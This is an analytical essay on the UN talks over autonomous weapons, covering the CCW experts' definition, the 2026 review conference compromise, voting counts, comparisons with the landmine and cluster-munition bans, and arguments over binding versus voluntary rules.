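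Allison and colleagues expect public opinion to shape the use of newer weapons, including conventional ones with AI targeting, although they tested none. Their article for a wider readership, the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, adds that people seem comfortable with force that looks precise, and that this gives governments a reason to prefer it. The same reasoning would favour autonomous weapons if armies can present them as precise.

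### Where autonomous weapons resemble these weapons

Of these weapons, mines are the most similar to autonomous weapons, because the user of either does not know in advance whom it will hit. The Mine Ban Treaty already distinguishes mines by human control, forbidding those that the victim sets off but permitting those that a soldier detonates by remote command. A rule can therefore depend on who triggers a weapon, and armies have operated under one for more than 25 years.

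Public disapproval also appears to be wider than it was for cluster munitions. In Carpenter's 2013 survey, nearly 40 percent of Americans strongly opposed autonomous weapons, a larger share than strongly supported a cluster munitions ban in 2023. The survey questions differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a campaign against autonomous weapons would not have to start with an indifferent public.

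Victims are a much harder problem for campaigners against autonomous weapons. When someone loses a leg in a peaceful field, the likely cause is a mine, and unexploded bomblets lie on the ground where anyone can photograph them. But the wreck of a drone that chose its own target looks like the wreck of one that a pilot steered. Mines and bomblets also go on killing after a war, when no commander can plead military necessity, while most autonomous weapons destroy themselves or run out of power within hours. Campaigners could act before there are many victims, as with blinding lasers, but armies had fielded few such lasers in 1995, whereas weapons like the Harpy are decades old.

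Autonomous weapons may also be harder to stigmatize because they promise to be more useful. Blinding lasers offered armies little, and most of the countries that gave up mines faced no invasion. Computer guidance has already helped Ukrainian drones, and removing the pilot altogether would free them from radio links. The exits from the mine treaty suggest that governments near Russia would reject or leave a treaty that banned such weapons.

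A clear category can reduce this problem if it leaves armies an alternative. The laser protocol allows rangefinders, and the Mine Ban Treaty allows mines designed to destroy vehicles. The cluster convention exempts weapons with fewer than ten heavy submunitions if each one detects and attacks a single target and can deactivate itself. Governments counted the ability to find a target in these weapons' favor because they expected fewer duds and a smaller area of destruction. A similar compromise in the talks on autonomous weapons would forbid machines to select people as targets but allow them to select missiles, radars or tanks.

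A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to check than the earlier bans. An inspector can open a mine and see what sets it off, but a software change may switch a drone from attacking tanks to attacking soldiers.

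## Talks on rules for autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the same UN convention they used to ban blinding lasers. After 13 years, its 128 members agreed in November 2026 to draft a text by 2028, but left open whether it would be binding. Most states that have taken a position want it to be binding, but members decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia oppose binding rules.

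### From a campaign to a draft text

Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that paid for the 2020 Ipsos poll, started in April 2013. Some of its founders had worked on the landmine ban, and they followed a similar plan. That November, CCW members agreed to hold informal talks. In 2016 they set up a group of government experts, which spent several years arguing about what an autonomous weapon is and whether the laws of war already cover it. At their 2021 review conference, CCW members could not agree to start negotiations.

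In 2023 they gave the experts the more practical task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (CCW, 2025). Diplomats use "instrument" for any agreed text, binding or not. A protocol is a binding addition to the CCW, like the laser ban. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the experts, revised a draft from one session to the next.

Pressure from outside the meetings was mostly moral. Campaigners cited their polls and the Martens Clause. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted a binding agreement by 2026. WZDM quotes him calling machines that kill without human control "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant". ThePrint reports that In den Bosch was already saying in March 2026 that the deadline would realistically be missed.

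The appeals did coincide with growing support from governments. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft. A year later the number had reached 76, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seventy of those states belonged to the CCW, a majority of its members. Automated Decision Research is the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, but it lists the states by name, so anyone can check its count.

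Under the consensus rule, a majority could not start negotiations. The members' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on UN meetings. Delegates skipped the general debate, in which governments that wanted a treaty would normally have made their case.

### Who supports what

The First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, decides by majority, so no single state can block a vote. Supporters of new rules have therefore submitted a resolution there every year since 2023.

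| Year | Votes in favour | What the resolution requested |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | A report on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161 | Consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | Completion of the experts' elements, "with a view to future negotiation" |
| 2026 | 163 | That CCW members "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

Stop Killer Robots (2025) gives the wording of the 2025 resolution, and Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, gives the wording for 2026. Support stayed close to 160 states while the resolutions went from requesting a report to requesting negotiations, so many governments now accept more than they did at first. The United States moved in the opposite direction, voting for the 2023 resolution but, on 29 October 2026, against the latest one, together with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. Nine states abstained,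 including China.

An instrument can be voluntary, so the 163 votes cannot all be counted as support for a treaty. Several other figures in circulation measure different things.

| States | What they support | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 163 | Negotiations on "an instrument" | The UN, in a recorded vote |
| 130 | A binding agreement in general | Automated Decision Research |
| 98 | A binding agreement, or openness to negotiating one, at the November conference | Stop Killer Robots |
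| 76 | Negotiations based on the experts' text | Automated Decision Research |

The campaign Stop Killer Robots published the count of 98 halfway through the conference, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news service Jurist describes the same 98 states more loosely, as "supporting or open to" a binding agreement. If all 98 are members of the convention, they make up about three quarters of it, a large majority even if some were only open to the idea.

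### What the experts agreed in September

The experts had until 4 September 2026 to finish. That day, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that American and Russian opposition might prevent agreement even on a non-binding text. The experts reached agreement, but only after weakening the text.

According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), the experts treated an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapon and technology that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. They excluded cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing. A drone that a soldier sends against a particular tank would not count, even if it steers itself, but a drone sent to find any tank within ten kilometres would.

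The text lists ways for states to comply with the laws of war. States should use these weapons under responsible human command and control, limit the types of target, the area and the duration, and be able to stop an attack where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too much. Human responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines".

Any army with a chain of command could claim to do most of this already. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written before the final session, praised the draft for capturing areas of agreement. After the session, according to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC complained that the experts had restated general principles without agreeing on what to prohibit. It wants two bans, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on those whose behaviour the user cannot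 predict. The second ban had wide support but was dropped from the final text.

### What governments wanted in November

The experts' mandate ended with the Seventh Review Conference, which began in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Members had to decide what should follow, and several governments had made proposals.

| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
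| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru | A protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding text | End of 2029 | 10 a year |
| What members decided | An instrument of undecided status | 2028 | 10 a year |

Schialer, who was due to chair one of the conference's main committees, released his draft as a compromise on 23 October. It included the binding outcome that the seven states wanted but allowed a year longer to reach it.

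The American paper of 4 November argued that a voluntary text is easier to revise as technology changes, and that states can apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The United States also objects to fixed standards of human control. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes how American delegates opposed them in March, when other governments wanted binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life.

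Russia holds that existing law governs these weapons and that any rules must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Britain has taken a similar view of the law. It did not join the 50 states, led by Ireland, that called on 22 October for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report.

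France and Germany did join, having moved a long way from 2017, when they proposed only a political declaration. They had also backed the working paper that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted for 44 states, though that paper proposed negotiations on an instrument and left open whether the instrument should be binding.

### The conference

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they moved their main discussions behind closed doors. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reconstructs what happened to Schialer's proposal in those discussions. He works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but he describes the changes in wording in enough detail to show who conceded what.

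Most members supported the proposal early in the week. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed language. The draft listed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday the supporters of a treaty began to give way. The proposed protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and delegates then removed that phrase.

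At about two on Saturday morning, the proposal on the screen was to negotiate an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, both terms were gone. Members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

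日本時事新聞 reports that the decision also requires the experts to specify which principles of the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states can carry them out, and to consider whether the law needs further development. They will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and for another ten days in 2028. Their report to the members' meeting in 2028 must recommend a legal form for the text, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. The experts also work by consensus, so either the United States or Russia can block that recommendation.

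The new mandate is a small advance on the old one because the experts must now write the text itself, not only its elements. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called it a significant step forward. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who spoke of a "significant achievement" but also of a glass half full or half empty. Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate". Before the conference, it had urged states to reject any mandate without a specified outcome as a waste of resources, but they accepted one.

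### Voluntary rules and the new command

The American directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" and does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. It requires senior officials to review most such weapons, but the deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The 2023 version was still the policy in 2026, and the House committee's plan to extend it to targeting software had not become law. Until Congress puts the requirements into law, the Pentagon can rewrite them, as it rewrote the rules on drone strikes and landmines.

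The United States launched a political declaration on military AI in The Hague in February 2023 as its alternative to a treaty. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. In a submission to the UN, the United States describes ten measures that apply to every military use of AI. They include senior oversight of the most consequential uses, operator training, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. In September 2026, after three years of drafting, the CCW experts agreed on measures close to those the United States had already accepted voluntarily.

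The Pentagon plans for its Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's drone programmes and begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo that DefenseScoop reported on in December 2026. Officials wrote the memo on 30 November, nine days after the conference ended. The command's creation does not mean that the United States is about to field many autonomous weapons, because much of what the command runs will probably still have human pilots or operators. But it will have a budget, a staff and a deadline that falls before the Geneva experts' deadline.

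### The argument that legitimacy is a lever

Some supporters of a treaty think that public disapproval can make up for their lack of military power. They assume that the public objects to autonomous weapons, that governments care about this, that a treaty can define the category of weapon the public objects to, and that states that refuse to join face stigma, which leads some of them to change what they do. The United States, for example, largely stopped using landmines for two decades without joining the ban. On this argument, the treaty would raise L in the first section's inequality for members, because they would be breaking a promise, and the stigma would raise it for all other states.

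The premise about the public is mostly sound, but weaker than campaigners' polls suggest. In the latest one, by the polling company Dynata and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, 94 percent of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. Løvold reports similar results for France and Germany. But respondents could agree to control a weapon without giving it up. In the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues, Britons were divided over a system that destroys enemy units by itself. Public support for rules is very broad, but opposition to the weapon depends more on how well it works and who else has it.

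### Do governments care?

Britain is a good test of whether such support sways governments, because its government declined to back the Irish-led statement a few weeks after that poll appeared. If 94 percent support had much political weight, ministers would have found it awkward to stay out. They could stay out because few people choose a party for its policy on the CCW. Supporters of a treaty would reply that France and Germany, whose publics gave similar answers, did sign the statement.

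Public opinion probably does not explain why France and Germany differ from Britain. Germany's new attack drones leave the decision to an operator, so the experts' definition seems to exclude them as long as the operator picks the specific target. Germany would give up little by joining a treaty now, as Canada gave up little by joining the mine ban in 1997. Governments may care about legitimacy enough to support a rule they already follow.

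Finland fits that explanation less well. It was leaving the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia when it joined the 2025 working paper supporting negotiations on autonomous weapons. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the treaty for the same reason but did not join the paper. Finland committed itself only to talks on a text whose status was undecided. Its signature shows that a state that fears Russia can still support such talks, but not that Finland would accept a ban.

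The United States and Russia both stayed in the talks, possibly because they were sensitive to criticism. The United States proposed its own text with a five-year timetable, and Russia's delegate reportedly blamed missing instructions instead of defending the weapons. Governments that felt no legitimacy cost would have less reason to make excuses. However, a state that stays in a consensus forum keeps its veto and gives up almost nothing, so both would probably have stayed even if they were indifferent to criticism.

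Closed meetings also let states refuse with less damage to their legitimacy. The conference's final document does not name the states that objected or give their reasons, and the public knows about Russia's part mainly because people in the building told reporters. By contrast, votes in the First Committee are on the record, including the one in which the United States voted alongside North Korea.

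### Can a treaty define the category?

The experts' most useful result was agreement on a definition. In its submission to the UN, the United States had complained that governments disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and therefore about what to do. It had also said no definition was needed, because the laws of war apply to every weapon. Members have now formally endorsed the September elements, including the description of an autonomous weapon.

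The definition fits public opinion fairly well, since people object most to weapons that kill without a person's decision. But a treaty based on it would not cover the uses of AI in recent wars that have caused the most controversy. The programs that proposed targets in Gaza and Iran fall outside the definition whenever an officer approves the specific target and the time of attack, even if the officer spends only 20 seconds on the name. Most Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance also fall outside it.

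The definition includes weapons that few people object to, such as guns that shoot down missiles. A ban on the whole category would therefore fail, and the ICRC proposes two narrower bans to avoid this problem. The ban on targeting people is simple to state and has a precedent in the mine treaty. The ban on unpredictable weapons is much harder to apply, because governments would have to agree how much uncertainty is too much. They are unlikely to agree because the United States refuses to accept fixed thresholds.

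### What refusing has cost

The premise that states suffer consequences for opposing rules has the least support so far. Since October, the United States and Russia have voted against the resolution and blocked negotiations. Campaigners, the ICRC and some governments have criticized them, but no ally is known to have withheld anything in response. China abstained and attracted very little criticism. Only weeks have passed, so it is too soon to rule out later effects, and stigma against mines also took years to change what American officials did.

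The companies' record gives a little more support. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon needed seven months to replace it. A treaty could turn such refusals into law. If members promised not to make or transfer banned weapons, as members of the mine treaty do, a manufacturer in a member state could not sell them to a non-member. Governments outside the treaty would then lose suppliers, which would affect them more than a critical press release. The loss would be substantial only if states with important arms or chip industries joined, and the United States, Israel and China show no sign of doing so.

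### Voluntary rules, or a treaty outside the CCW

Supporters of voluntary rules say that a treaty would mainly restrain the wrong countries. Breaking Defense (2023) summarises the American fear that a treaty would hamper useful and even life-saving technology in the states that obeyed it, and would not address the dangers of faulty algorithms elsewhere in the armed forces. The second objection is strong, because a declaration on all military AI covers target lists and planning software.

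Japan made a related argument in a 2024 statement. It said it had no intention of developing lethal weapons without any human involvement, but that it wanted effective rules more than binding ones and that the leading military powers had to take part. 日本時事新聞 points out that Russia and North Korea voted against the October resolution and China abstained, so a treaty without them would bind Japan but not these neighbours.

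Voluntary rules are easy to drop. Obama's strike policy lasted about four years and Google's weapons pledge less than seven. Leaving the mine treaty took six months' notice and a public explanation, a modest obstacle but more than a new memo requires. The political declaration also has no inspections or penalties. A state that has endorsed it loses little legitimacy by ignoring it, because outsiders seldom find out.

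Campaigners draw the opposite conclusion from the same deadlock. Løvold writes that states serious about the problem must now address it elsewhere, as Canada did with mines and Norway with cluster munitions. A group of willing states could invite others to a conference, or supporters could take a text to the UN General Assembly. Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did the latter in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus, and the Assembly adopted the treaty by vote within days.

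That route would avoid the veto and let governments restore the prohibitions dropped in Geneva. But it might produce a treaty whose members had no plans to build the weapons. The mine ban had an effect partly because many of its members owned large stocks, but only a few armies are close to relying on autonomous weapons. Supporters could answer that this is the best time to act because it is easier to forgo a weapon than to destroy one, as Finland found when it decided it wanted mines again.

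Canada's landmine process ended in 1997 with 122 states signing a finished treaty. The 98 states in Stop Killer Robots' count are a promising start by that standard, but they have supported or said they are open to a binding agreement without yet having to accept a particular prohibition.
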